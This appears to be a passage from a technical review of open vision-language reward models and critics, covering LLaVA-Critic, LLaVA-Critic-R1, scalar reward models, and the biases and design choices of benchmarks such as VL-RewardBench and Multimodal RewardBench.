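The 7B critic did best when trained on both single scores and comparisons. On human-labelled pairs from a benchmark outside the training data, it reached 68.9%, compared with 66.4% when trained only on single scores and 65.9% when trained only on comparisons.

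### Agreement with GPT-4o and agreement with people

Xiong and colleagues first compared the critic's scores with GPT-4o's on 14,174 answers from 13 models. They then used MLLM-as-a-Judge, a human-labeled benchmark whose tasks and prompts did not appear in the training data. The table gives correlations for scores and pairwise accuracy for comparisons, excluding pairs that people judged a tie.

| Judge | Correlation with GPT-4o's scores | Correlation with human scores | Accuracy on human-labelled pairs |
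|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.364 | 0.151 | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.732 | 0.314 | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.634 | 0.287 | 70.1% |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.754 | 0.393 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.439 | 73.6% |

The first column measures how closely LLaVA-Critic imitates GPT-4o. GPT-4o generated both the critic's training scores and the test's reference scores, using the same judging prompts. If GPT-4o doesn't penalize an error in an answer, the critic gets a better result by not penalizing it either. A perfect copy of GPT-4o would have a correlation of 1 in the first column but only 0.439 in the second.

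Critic training improved agreement with the human labels, but much less for the larger model. The 7B model gained almost 14 points in pairwise accuracy and the 72B model gained 1.4. In another test, on 2,000 pairs that visitors to a public comparison site had voted on, LLaVA-Critic-72B reached 73.6%, GPT-4o 73.4%, and the 72B model without critic training 70.8%. A strong general model can thus be nearly as accurate without critic training, at least on comparisons.

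The choice of base model also explains most of LLaVA-Critic's lead over Prometheus-Vision. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the 7B version of Prometheus-Vision has a correlation of 0.213 with human scores, against 0.314 for LLaVA-Critic-7B. When Xiong and colleagues trained Prometheus-Vision's base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on their own data, the correlation was only 0.228. Their data did enable this model to compare two answers, whereas Prometheus-Vision couldn't follow the prompt for that task.

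The averages hide large differences between kinds of image. On ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset, critic training raised the 7B model's accuracy from 46.2% to 77.1%. On charts, accuracy fell from 54.3% to 48.8%, no better than guessing. The chart results may be wrong, however, because the benchmark's creators reported 84.9% for GPT-4V on charts, while Xiong and colleagues, who had to rewrite part of the evaluation code, got 49.5%. The critic's agreement with people also doesn't extend to every language, since a test in 25 languages found accuracy close to chance.

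### From verdicts to training pairs

Xiong and colleagues also used LLaVA-Critic to produce training data for DPO. The policy generates $K$ answers to a question about an image, and the critic compares each pair of answers in both orders, which takes $K(K-1)$ comparisons. Their experiments used five answers, so each question took 20 comparisons.

In each comparison, the critic gives answer $y_j$ a score $a_{ij}$ relative to answer $y_i$. The reward for an answer is the sum of its scores against the others, minus the sum of their scores against it:

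$$r_i = \sum_{k \neq i} a_{ki} - \sum_{l \neq i} a_{il}$$

The minus sign is essential, because adding the two sums would reward an answer when its rivals scored well against it.

Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and a score of 1 means an answer is as good as the one it is compared with.

| Measured against | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.9 | – | 0.6 |
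| C | 1.3 | 1.5 | – |

An answer's reward is the sum of its column minus the sum of its row. For A, this is (0.9 + 1.3) − (1.2 + 0.7) = 0.3. For B, it is 2.7 − 1.5 = 1.2, and for C it is 1.3 − 2.8 = −1.5. B becomes the chosen answer, C becomes the rejected one, and A is not used.

This calculation removes a simple form of position bias. If the critic always gives the second answer in the prompt an extra 0.2, every score in the table rises by 0.2. Each reward adds two scores and subtracts two, so the extra points cancel. They don't cancel if the bonus varies from pair to pair, which could happen if the critic relies on position only when two answers are close.

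After one round of DPO on these pairs, the improved policy generates new answers and the process repeats. Xiong and colleagues ran three rounds.

### How much the critic's feedback adds

Xiong and colleagues trained the same policy, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, with feedback from several sources to see whether the critic's feedback was better than the others'. In-the-Wild, WildVision and LiveBench test open-ended answers about images, and MMHal-Bench tests hallucination. Higher scores are better on all four.

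| Source of feedback | In-the-Wild | WildVision | LiveBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 90.7 | 54.0 | 77.1 | 3.19 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B itself | 98.6 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 3.79 |
| LLaVA-RLHF reward model | 97.5 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 4.01 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 100.3 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 3.91 |
| GPT-4o | 100.6 | 67.1 | 86.4 | 3.79 |

LLaVA-Critic beats the LLaVA-RLHF reward model on three of these four benchmarks, and on five of the six in the full comparison. The older reward model does better on MMHal-Bench, and it was trained on human comparisons that prioritized avoiding hallucination. With the 72B policy and critic, LLaVA-Critic wins on all six, and its lead on WildVision grows from 3.2 to 4.8 points. It does about as well as GPT-4o, which would have cost roughly $690 for three rounds.

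Most of the improvement doesn't depend on critic training, though. When LLaVA-OneVision-7B judged its own answers without this training, the WildVision score rose by 12.6 points, and critic training added another 0.7 points.

The comparison also does not show that critics give better feedback than scalar models in general, because the LLaVA-RLHF reward model has an older and weaker base model than LLaVA-Critic and was trained on far less data. A fairer test would be to train a scalar model from LLaVA-OneVision on the same 40,100 pairs.

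GPT models also grade these benchmarks, and LLaVA-Critic learned to imitate GPT-4o using judging prompts from three of the four benchmarks in the table. Training a policy on its feedback therefore partly trains the policy to write answers that GPT graders prefer. LLaVA-Critic also beats the older reward model on LiveBench, which wasn't a source of prompts, so its advantage isn't limited to familiar prompts. But the 7B policy's scores barely changed on two tests with fixed answers, going from 80.8 to 80.3 on MMBench and from 61.7 to 62.3 on MMStar. The policy got better at the kind of open-ended answer that GPT models rate highly, but there is little sign that it got better at understanding images.

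The critic can also improve results without further training of the policy. When it picked the best of five answers from the trained 7B policy, the In-the-Wild score rose from 100.3 to 102.0.

### LLaVA-Critic-R1 and the checkable verdict

LLaVA-Critic learned by copying GPT-4o's explanations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, removed the explanations and kept only the image, question, two answers and label from the 40,000 pairs. Their model has to work out its own reasons before it gives a verdict, which reverses the order in LLaVA-Critic's pairs. A simple program then checks the verdict against the label, so the task suits reinforcement learning. The reward is

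$$r = 0.9\, r_{\text{pref}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}}$$

where $r_{\text{pref}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the reasoning and verdict are in the required format. Both are otherwise 0.

Training uses GRPO, so the model judges each pair several times and learns from the differences in reward between its attempts. If every attempt is formatted correctly and the verdicts are all right or all wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that pair.

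Although the check is exact, the label may be wrong. About 25,000 of the 40,000 labels come from GPT-4V's ratings, so the model is rewarded for agreeing with GPT-4V even where GPT-4V misread the image.

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model. Its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 61.5 on VL-RewardBench and from 71.8 to 74.7 on MM-RLHF, two benchmarks for vision-language reward models. They also tested the critic on ordinary questions, which its training had not included. Its score on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, rose from 67.8 to 74.0. Its average over 24 benchmarks rose 3.1 points, from 54.3 to 57.4, which Wang and colleagues report as a relative gain of 5.7%. The gain is about the same without the two reward-model benchmarks.

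### Where the gains come from

Wang and colleagues ran several experiments that help separate the possible causes. In one, they told the original model to reason before answering, without training it. In another, they used reinforcement learning but rewarded only the format. They also fine-tuned the model on LLaVA-Critic's 40,000 comparisons, including GPT-4o's explanations, as Xiong and colleagues had done with a different base model. The perception column is the average of seven tests of general image understanding.

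| Version of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | Judging | MathVista | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 61.3 | 67.8 | 58.6 |
| Told to reason first | 62.0 | 69.6 | 57.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on format only | 62.6 | 70.2 | 57.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the pairs | 62.0 | 66.5 | 56.0 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 68.1 | 74.0 | 60.7 |

Instructing the model to reason first accounts for 1.8 of the 6.2 points gained on MathVista, and training on the format accounts for another 0.6. The remaining 3.8 points appear only when the model is also rewarded for correct verdicts.

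Supervised fine-tuning hardly improved judging and made the model worse at answering questions. Using all 113,000 samples from LLaVA-Critic raised the judging average to 62.5 at best. This suggests that LLaVA-Critic-7B improved so much partly because its base model judged poorly before training. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned first and then used reinforcement learning, the best version scored higher than LLaVA-Critic-R1 on MM-RLHF, at 77.0, but lower on VL-RewardBench and on most ordinary questions.

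The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the learning method, because the supervised model was trained on pairs that give the verdict before the reasons, while the reinforcement-learning model was trained to reason first. If the benchmark prompts also require reasoning first, the second model has an advantage. Fine-tuning the supervised model on explanations that lead up to the verdict would make the comparison fairer.

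Learning to answer questions doesn't seem to improve judging in the same way. ThinkLite-VL-7B, trained from the same base model on questions with known answers, averages 57.2 on the judging benchmarks, 4 points below the base. Critic training afterwards raised this to 64.9. In the opposite order, training on questions reduced LLaVA-Critic-R1's judging average from 68.1 to 62.9. A developer who wants one model for both answering and judging would therefore do better to put critic training last.

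LLaVA-Critic-R1 can both answer questions and judge answers, so it can choose among its own answers. Wang and colleagues had it write 128 answers to each question and compare them in a knockout tournament. This raised its MathVista score from 74.0 to 78.9. Taking the most common answer gave 76.4, and using the original Qwen model as the judge gave 77.1. On MathVision, a harder set of mathematical questions, the tournament raised the score from 30.6 to 44.1.

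At least one of the 128 answers was correct for 94.8% of the MathVista questions, so the critic often failed to pick a correct answer when there was one. That figure overstates what a perfect critic could achieve by sound judgement, because some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. On a question with four options, 128 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

### Whether the critic sees better

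Wang and colleagues argue that critic training improves visual perception as well as reasoning. To choose between two descriptions of a photograph, the model has to notice which one matches the image. The perception scores partly support this. Having the model reason before answering lowered them, and training on that format didn't restore them, but critic training raised them above the original level. The model also improved from 79.0 to 81.5 on V*, a test of finding small details in large images.

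Other results fit this explanation less well. On a benchmark of very simple visual questions, such as whether two circles overlap, the score fell from 49.3 to 48.2. The gain on MathVista was also unusually large with this base model. The same training raised MathVista scores by only 0.5 to 1.0 points in four other models, although judging improved considerably in the three for which Wang and colleagues report it.

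A model can also score higher on image questions by making better use of the same visual information. It might check its arithmetic more carefully, read the question more closely or rule out implausible options. The training pairs could teach these habits even where their labels can be predicted from the text, because the reward depends only on the final verdict and not on whether the reasoning used the image.

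The experiment lacks a control that Li and colleagues used for scalar reward models, a second model trained on the same pairs without the images. If this second model also scored about 74 on MathVista when tested with images, the gain would have come from reasoning or from cues in the text. If it stayed near 70.2, the score from training on the format alone, that would be good evidence that comparing answers with the images present had taught the model to attend more closely to images.

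## Other open vision-language reward models and the benchmarks that rank them

LLaVA-Critic-R1 gained 2.9 points on MM-RLHF and almost 11 on VL-RewardBench. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) reports that MM-RLHF has only 170 pairs, so the gain there amounts to five pairs. Interpreting the gain on VL-RewardBench requires knowing where its pairs came from and why one answer in each pair was labeled as better.

### VL-RewardBench and the pairs that small models got wrong

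*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 pairs: 749 on hallucination, 318 on reasoning and 183 on general questions about images. The hallucination pairs come from the preference datasets POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. The general pairs come from VLFeedback and from WildVision, a site where users vote on answers. The original labels in RLHF-V and WildVision came from people, and those in VLFeedback came from GPT-4V. In POVID, the rejected answer is a good image description with errors added on purpose.

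To find hard pairs, Li, Wei and colleagues had four small vision-language models judge each pair three times, with the answers in random order. They kept a pair only if every model got it wrong in most of its three judgments, which left 3,785 pairs. Five of the researchers then checked these by hand and discarded pairs with a wrong label, a poor image or two correct answers that differed only in style, which left 932.

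This kind of filter collects labelling errors as well as hard questions. Suppose 500 of 10,000 pairs have the wrong label, and all four models reject 60% of the wrong labels but only 10% of the right ones. The filter keeps 300 mislabelled pairs and 950 correctly labelled ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 24%. Checking the pairs by hand was therefore essential. Agreement between the checkers on a sample of 100 pairs averaged a kappa of 0.70, so some doubtful labels probably remain.

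The reasoning pairs didn't go through this filter. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions from MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, and MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems. Li, Wei and colleagues paired answers whose lengths differed by less than 10%. GPT-4o proposed a label for each pair, and the researchers checked it against the known solution. The chosen answer is the correct one, or the more complete one if both are correct.

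In most VL-RewardBench pairs, the chosen answer is the one without a factual error about the picture. The researchers tagged 895 pairs by type of error, and 531 of those depend on whether an object is present. So a high score mainly shows that a reward model notices invented objects.

The filter also explains why many models score below 50%. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filter models, gets 19.1% of the hallucination pairs right, and its 72-billion-parameter version gets 32.8%. On randomly drawn pairs with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models scored above 95%.

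Li, Wei and colleagues conclude that judges are weaker at perception than at reasoning. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the pairs about an object's presence, while the average error on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. This comparison can't support the conclusion, because pairs about objects were included only if four models got them wrong, and the reasoning pairs weren't filtered this way.

### Multimodal RewardBench and its answer keys

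*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) has 5,211 pairs on general instructions, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. The pairs were not selected based on judges' mistakes. The public version has 4,711 pairs because the licence for a hateful memes dataset doesn't allow redistribution.

Paid experts labelled the 2,421 pairs on general instructions, college-level knowledge and mathematics, with three people per pair. The labels for the other 2,790 come from existing answers. For a short visual question, the chosen answer is the correct option and the rejected answer is a wrong one.

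For knowledge and mathematics, one model wrote ten answers to each question. Yasunaga and colleagues dropped questions where all ten were right or all were wrong, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each remaining question. The paired answers have a similar style because they come from the same model. They then dropped 40% of the pairs because experts found flaws in the reasoning behind the correct answer.

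Only 654 of the 5,211 pairs record an ordinary preference, where both answers are correct or both are incorrect and people like one better. In nearly all the others, the chosen answer is the correct one, so a judge that can solve the problem itself has a large advantage. GPT-4o picked the correct answer for 87.2% of the short visual questions but for only 62.6% of the pairs of long general answers.

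### Multimodal RewardBench 2 and human taste in images

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of answers for each of four tasks. In three tasks the answers contain generated images: pictures made from a description, edited photographs, or text interleaved with pictures, such as an illustrated guide. The fourth task is reasoning about images, and its answers are text, sometimes with sketches.

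For the three image tasks, nine models judged each pair in both orders. Hu and colleagues discarded a pair if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, meaning at least 17 of 18. They applied this filter before people labelled the pairs, so it removed pairs whether the models' shared verdict was right or wrong.

Three paid annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues dropped pairs with strong disagreement, ties or an average near the middle, and kept about half. The annotators agree 95.6% of the time on the pairs that were kept. Hu and colleagues compare judges with this human agreement rate, but it is high partly because they removed the disputed pairs.

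For the reasoning task, annotators marked whether the reasoning in each answer was sound. The chosen answer has the right result and no major errors, and the rejected answer has a wrong result or faulty reasoning. The reasoning task, which makes up a quarter of the benchmark, therefore tests whether a model can check arguments, while the rest tests whether it agrees with people's preferences about images.

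### Skywork-VL Reward, a scalar model

In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a scalar model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the usual scoring head and Bradley-Terry loss. They froze the image encoder, so training could change how the model uses visual information but not what the encoder extracts from the picture.

The training set has about 190,000 pairs, of which about 70% include images. The public part consists of LLaVA-Critic's data, RLAIF-V and a collection of text-only pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a preliminary reward model on this part and used it to find pairs in which the chosen answer scored low or only slightly above the rejected one. GPT-4o then wrote a new chosen answer for those pairs. The new answers make the difference in quality clearer but give many chosen answers GPT-4o's style, which a reward model could learn to prefer. The other 50,000 or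 so pairs are the company's own human comparisons of answers to mathematics and science problems.

On VL-RewardBench, training raised the score on hallucination pairs from 42.0% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, used as a judge, to 80.0% for Skywork-VL Reward. The score on reasoning pairs fell from 63.0% to 61.0%, so the mathematics and science data brought no visible gain on this benchmark.

Skywork-VL Reward's hallucination score may be inflated, because the model may have seen some of the test pairs in training. RLAIF-V is both part of its training data and a source of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs. If, for example, the model had seen 300 of the 749 hallucination pairs and got all of those right, its accuracy on the other 449 would be about 67%, not 80%.

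Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, built a similar scalar model, IXC-2.5-Reward. Its scoring head uses the average hidden state over all tokens instead of only the last token's. They removed pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one, so that the model wouldn't learn to score answers higher just for being long. Their training data also includes RLAIF-V, as well as VLFeedback and WildVision, so the caveat about overlap applies too.

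Later scalar models score answers differently. VL-MDR, from *Learning What Matters* (2026), selects the qualities that matter for a given question and combines its scores for them. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model that saves computation by scoring several answers in a single pass. The paper reports that the model has the best average score among open models on six benchmarks. But when answers share an input, their order can influence the scores, so the model may lose the protection against position bias that scalar models usually have.

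### Judges that reason before the verdict

R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think are open judges that, like LLaVA-Critic-R1, reason before giving a verdict and are trained with reinforcement learning. A reward based only on whether the verdict is correct doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from poor reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict.

*Rationale Matters* (2026) addresses this problem with Proxy-GRM, a judge that writes its own rubric for each comparison. During training, a second model, the proxy, gives feedback on the rubric. Proxy-GRM scores 75.2% on VL-RewardBench, 1.4 points above UnifiedReward-Think and 3.3 above R1-Reward. It is again strongest on the hallucination category, where it scores 93.1% compared with 85.7% for R1-Reward.

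A lead of 1.4 points on this benchmark is about 18 pairs. The sampling error of a score near 75% is about 1.2 points, so the order of Proxy-GRM and UnifiedReward-Think could easily change on a new set of pairs. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) compares judges on video and uses a newer version of UnifiedReward, 3.0, with and without reasoning.

### Help from text-only preferences

Preference pairs with images are scarcer than text-only pairs. To compensate, RoVRM, a 2024 reward model based on LLaVA-1.5, is trained in three phases, first on text preferences, then on pairs that use image captions, and finally on pairs with images. The captions ease the move from text to images because they describe pictures in text, which the model has already been trained to score.

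*MSRL* (2026) uses a similar order for judges that reason, starting reinforcement learning with text preferences and ending with multimodal data. This greatly reduces the multimodal data needed in the final stage, and more text training continues to improve how well the judge evaluates images. Text can teach a judge to check a calculation or follow a rubric but not to count the people in a photograph, so this approach should help most where the base model already interprets images well enough.

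Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Skywork-VL Reward in the opposite order, starting with image pairs and adding text pairs in a second stage. It scores 90.1% on the English text benchmark RewardBench. Its base model scores 82.1% when used as a judge, and a text-only Skywork reward model scores 93.1%.

*Omni-Reward* (2025) extends reward models to video, audio and 3D objects. Users can state what a good answer should do, and the model evaluates answers by that criterion. The release includes 248,000 preference pairs and a nine-task benchmark called Omni-RewardBench. *Omni-RewardBench*, by Chan, Zhou and colleagues, presents a different benchmark with the same name, so scores reported under that name may not be comparable.

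### A reward model without preference labels

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without human preferences. They used image captions from the web as chosen answers and made rejected ones by editing a fact, so that "two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The edits preserve the style and, in most cases, the length. When they instead used captions of other images as rejected answers, the model reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on Multimodal RewardBench than the untrained base model.

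They trained only a linear scoring head, with a few thousand parameters, and left the vision-language model Qwen3-VL unchanged. The head reads a middle layer of the network, which worked 5.8 points better than the last layer in the 4-billion-parameter version. Training takes a batch of $B$ pairs at a time and sets each real caption against all the edited captions in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,\,j} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_i^{+} - s_j^{-})\big)$$

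Here $s_i^{+}$ is the score of the $i$-th real caption, $s_j^{-}$ is the score of the $j$-th edited one, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. With $B = 8$, each real caption is compared with eight edited ones, seven of them about other images. This loss also compares scores across prompts, so it sets a common baseline for them, which the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined.

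The head scores 72.4% on VL-RewardBench with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, above GPT-4o's 65.8%. It gets 81.0% of the hallucination pairs right but only 47.5% of the general ones, which is no better than guessing. A reward model can thus score high overall on VL-RewardBench by detecting altered facts, even if it predicts poorly which answer people would prefer.

### Scores of open and closed models

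The table gives accuracy in percent. VL-RewardBench has an overall score, which weights every pair equally, and a macro average, which weights its three categories equally. The VL-RewardBench figures for R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think are calculated from the margins in *Rationale Matters*. A dash means the table has no figure.

| Model | Access | VL-RewardBench (overall / macro) | Multimodal RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Reported by |
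|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | 65.8 / 62.4 | 71.5 | 59.7 | the three benchmark papers, 2024–2025 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | closed | 67.2 / 62.5 | 72.0 | – | the first two benchmark papers, 2024–2025 |
| GPT-5 | closed | – | – | 72.2 | Hu and colleagues, December 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | – | – | 76.3 | Hu and colleagues, December 2025 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B as a judge | open | – | – | 64.6 | Hu and colleagues, December 2025 |
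| IXC-2.5-Reward | open | 66.3 / 68.6 | – | – | Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | open | 73.1 / 69.0 | – | – | Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
| R1-Reward | open | 71.9 / – | 82.2 | – | *Rationale Matters*, March 2026 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | open | 73.8 / – | – | – | *Rationale Matters*, March 2026 |
| Proxy-GRM | open | 75.2 / – | 85.6 | – | *Rationale Matters*, March 2026 |
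| VL-MDR | open | 73.1 / 71.8 | – | – | *Learning What Matters*, April 2026 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with caption-trained head | open | 72.4 / 64.9 | 73.3 | 59.9 | Li, Fan and colleagues, October 2026 |

Open reward models outscore the closed models on the two older benchmarks, but those closed models date from 2024. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, where the closed models are newer, they lead the best open model in the original comparison by almost 12 points. The gap is widest in reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro scores 79.5% and no open model reaches 58%.

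Preference training helped less on this newer benchmark than the other columns suggest. Hu and colleagues tested an early UnifiedReward model on the reasoning pairs with text-only answers. It scored 55.1%, only 1.4 points above its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Qwen3-VL-32B reached 69.9% without special training. They suspect that newer output is out-of-distribution for reward models trained on the output of older systems.

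Later results cover only parts of the benchmark. In *Think Before You Score* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter reward model beats GPT-4.1 and every open model in the comparison on images generated from text. On edited photographs it reaches 58.2%, below the 67.3% that Hu and colleagues measured for Qwen3-VL-32B. It scores each image separately, however, so the two tests may not be comparable. *RubricRM* (2026) also covers only these two tasks. The open score of 64.6% is therefore a late-2025 figure for general models, not a current record, and the table has no closed model from 2026.

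### How weights and habits change the order

The ranking of two reward models can depend on how the benchmark averages its categories. On VL-RewardBench, Skywork-VL Reward leads IXC-2.5-Reward by 6.8 points overall, because hallucination makes up 60% of the pairs, but by only 0.4 points in the macro average. Zang and colleagues measured a macro average of 70.0% for IXC-2.5-Reward, which would put it ahead of Skywork-VL Reward.

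A single category can also reverse the ranking of two models. The safety category of Multimodal RewardBench includes 508 pairs with questions such as whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the right answer is always "unclear". The 2-billion-parameter version of the caption-trained model gets 99.8% of these right and the 8-billion version 18.7%. Li, Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to answer length, since one version tends to score longer answers higher and the other shorter ones. The larger version scores higher overall without the safety category (65.8% to 60.2%), but the smaller one scores higher with it (70.8% to 65.9%).

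Position bias is harder to find in the scores. Let $c$ be the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders, and $p$ the share on which its verdict depends on the order. Its expected accuracy is

$$c + \frac{p}{2}$$

A judge's accuracy score doesn't show how many of its errors come from position bias. This is true whether the benchmark counts both orders, as Hu and colleagues do, takes a majority over five random orders, as in VL-RewardBench, or uses one random order, as in Multimodal RewardBench. A judge that is right on 64% of pairs and wrong on 36%, regardless of order, scores 64%. So does a second judge that is right on 44%, wrong on 16% and influenced by position on the other 40%. A developer who runs the second judge in both orders and drops the inconsistent pairs would get the right verdict on 44 of every 60 remaining pairs, or 73%. The first judge would stay at 64%, because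 it has no inconsistent pairs to drop.

Judges also favor answers with pictures. In the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, some pairs contrast a text-only answer with one that includes sketches. GPT-5 was right on 88.2% of these pairs when the better answer had sketches and on 38.9% when the better answer was text-only. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference was 17.9 points.

The nine-model filter may slightly favour models that weren't part of it. GPT-5 was one of the nine, so it agreed with the majority on most of the discarded pairs and was probably right about them. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't one of the nine and might have got some of those pairs wrong. The filter can't explain Gemini's whole lead, which is largest on the reasoning pairs, where Hu and colleagues describe no such filter.

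### Whether a higher rank means better answers

Two of the benchmark papers report that a judge's rank predicts its best-of-N results well. Li, Wei and colleagues had six judges pick the best of eight answers to MMMU-Pro questions. The correlation between a judge's VL-RewardBench score and the resulting accuracy was 0.95 for one model's answers and 0.91 for another's. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Hu and colleagues tested seven judges on four tasks and found correlations above 0.8 for all four tasks.

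These correlations are calculated from only a few judges. With six judges, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.99. VL-RewardBench also takes reasoning pairs from MMMU-Pro. More importantly, the judges are general models of very different strength. A strong model can often solve the question itself and then pick the matching answer, which raises both its benchmark score and its best-of-N result.

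Li, Fan and colleagues compared reward models of more similar strength and found no such relationship. When their models picked from 16 answers in captioning and question answering, higher benchmark accuracy predicted neither larger nor smaller improvements. On hard questions where the most common answer was often wrong, the 2-billion-parameter version beat majority vote by 10.8 points and the 8-billion version by 7.2, although the larger one scores higher on VL-RewardBench. An untrained judge that preferred the answer with the higher probability gained 9.2 points.

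Two scoring heads trained on different parts of the edited captions get 59.7% and 60.3% on Multimodal RewardBench without the safety category. But one is 6.4 points better on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, while the other is 6.6 points better on reasoning.

The clearest conflict between benchmark scores and results in picking captions came from a head trained on answers from the model it was meant to help. An automatic check labelled the answers as right or wrong, giving 3,462 training pairs. Picking captions with this head cut the share that mention an absent object by 5.1 points, while the heads trained on edited captions brought no clear improvement. Yet it scores only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the others. Because the same kind of check supplied the labels and measured the result, the gain shows only that the captions mention fewer absent objects,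 which doesn't establish that they are better in general.

The two sets of results are compatible because benchmark rank separates weak judges from strong ones but is a poor guide for choosing between reward models a few points apart. This is partly because best-of-N compares answers from a single model, which is harder than comparing answers from different models. In text-to-image generation, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different models and 70.4% of pairs from the same model.

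There is less evidence about how useful these reward models are in training. Zang and colleagues used IXC-2.5-Reward in PPO and report better instruction following and open-ended conversation. Wang, Wang and colleagues report better reasoning after training on pairs that Skywork-VL Reward selected. These results show that training with a highly ranked reward model can help, but they don't establish that a higher rank leads to more improvement.

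Li, Fan and colleagues ran a single round of DPO and measured the share of captions that mentioned an object missing from the image. That share fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when a reward head trained on edited captions chose the preference pairs. It fell to 41.2% with random pairs and to 41.4% with a head trained on verified mistakes, although that head had been the best at picking captions. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the reward model's judgement, and neither its benchmark score nor its best-of-N result would have reliably predicted its value in training.

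## Reward models that can do without the image

A reward model can score well on a benchmark of image questions without using the images. Chosen and rejected answers can differ in length, style or relevance to the question, and a model can often rank them by those alone. Li, Wen and colleagues measured how much their scalar reward models, built on InternVL2-8B, relied on such differences.

### Visual grounding and three claims about it

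Visual grounding is the dependence of a verdict on what the image shows. A scalar reward model's verdict on two answers to question $q$ about image $v$ depends on the margin between their scores:

$$m(v) = r(v, q, a_1) - r(v, q, a_2)$$

Suppose that in $a_1$ the angles of a drawn triangle are listed as 27°, 73° and 80° and the triangle is labeled acute, while in $a_2$ they are listed as 27°, 53° and 100° and it is labeled obtuse. The margin should be positive for a drawing of the acute triangle and negative for a drawing of the obtuse one. If it is about the same for both drawings, the verdict isn't grounded in the image, even though it will be right for one of them.

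Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, give a similar definition for judges. A judge's grounding fails if it does better than guessing although the probabilities of its scores $s$ are about the same with and without the images:

$$\pi(s \mid p, A, B) \approx \pi(s \mid p, A, B \text{ without images})$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, and $A$ and $B$ are the two answers. The guessing condition excludes judges that ignore the image only because they pick at random.

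The statement that a reward model can do without the image may refer to any of three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone predicts a dataset's labels | Train and test a reward model without images on that dataset | Accuracy close to that of a model that had the images |
| A model trained with images keeps its accuracy without them | Remove the images only at test time | A small drop |
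| A model fails where text cues mislead | Test it on pairs whose text cues favour the rejected answer | Much lower accuracy than on other pairs |

A reward model can use the image when it has it and still score almost as well without it. For example, if the rejected captions in a dataset are both wordy and false, the model may learn to penalise both wordiness and factual errors. Without the image it can no longer check the facts, but it can still rank the captions by wordiness, so its accuracy barely drops.

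Predicting labels from text is sometimes reasonable, because an answer that contradicts itself or ignores the question is worse whatever the picture shows. *MSRL* also found that training on text-only preferences improves judges of images, which suggests that some of what a model learns from text is useful. But a text-only shortcut stops working on other data, so finding one requires a second dataset.

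### Three datasets and a drop of 23 points

Li and colleagues used three preference datasets that differ in how their answers and labels arose.

| Dataset | Training prompts | Source of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 79,258 | GPT-4V's ratings of four answers to each prompt |
| POVID | 16,336 | A standard answer against a version with added hallucinations |
| RLHF-V | 5,265 | A human correction against the model's original answer |

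They held out 1,000 VLFeedback prompts and 400 from each of the other two datasets for testing, and ensured that no image appeared in both training and test data. They then trained one reward model on each dataset for one pass with the Bradley-Terry loss. They froze the image encoder and trained the connecting network, the language model and the scoring head. Each row below shows one reward model's pairwise accuracy on the three test sets.

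| Trained on | VLFeedback test | POVID test | RLHF-V test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

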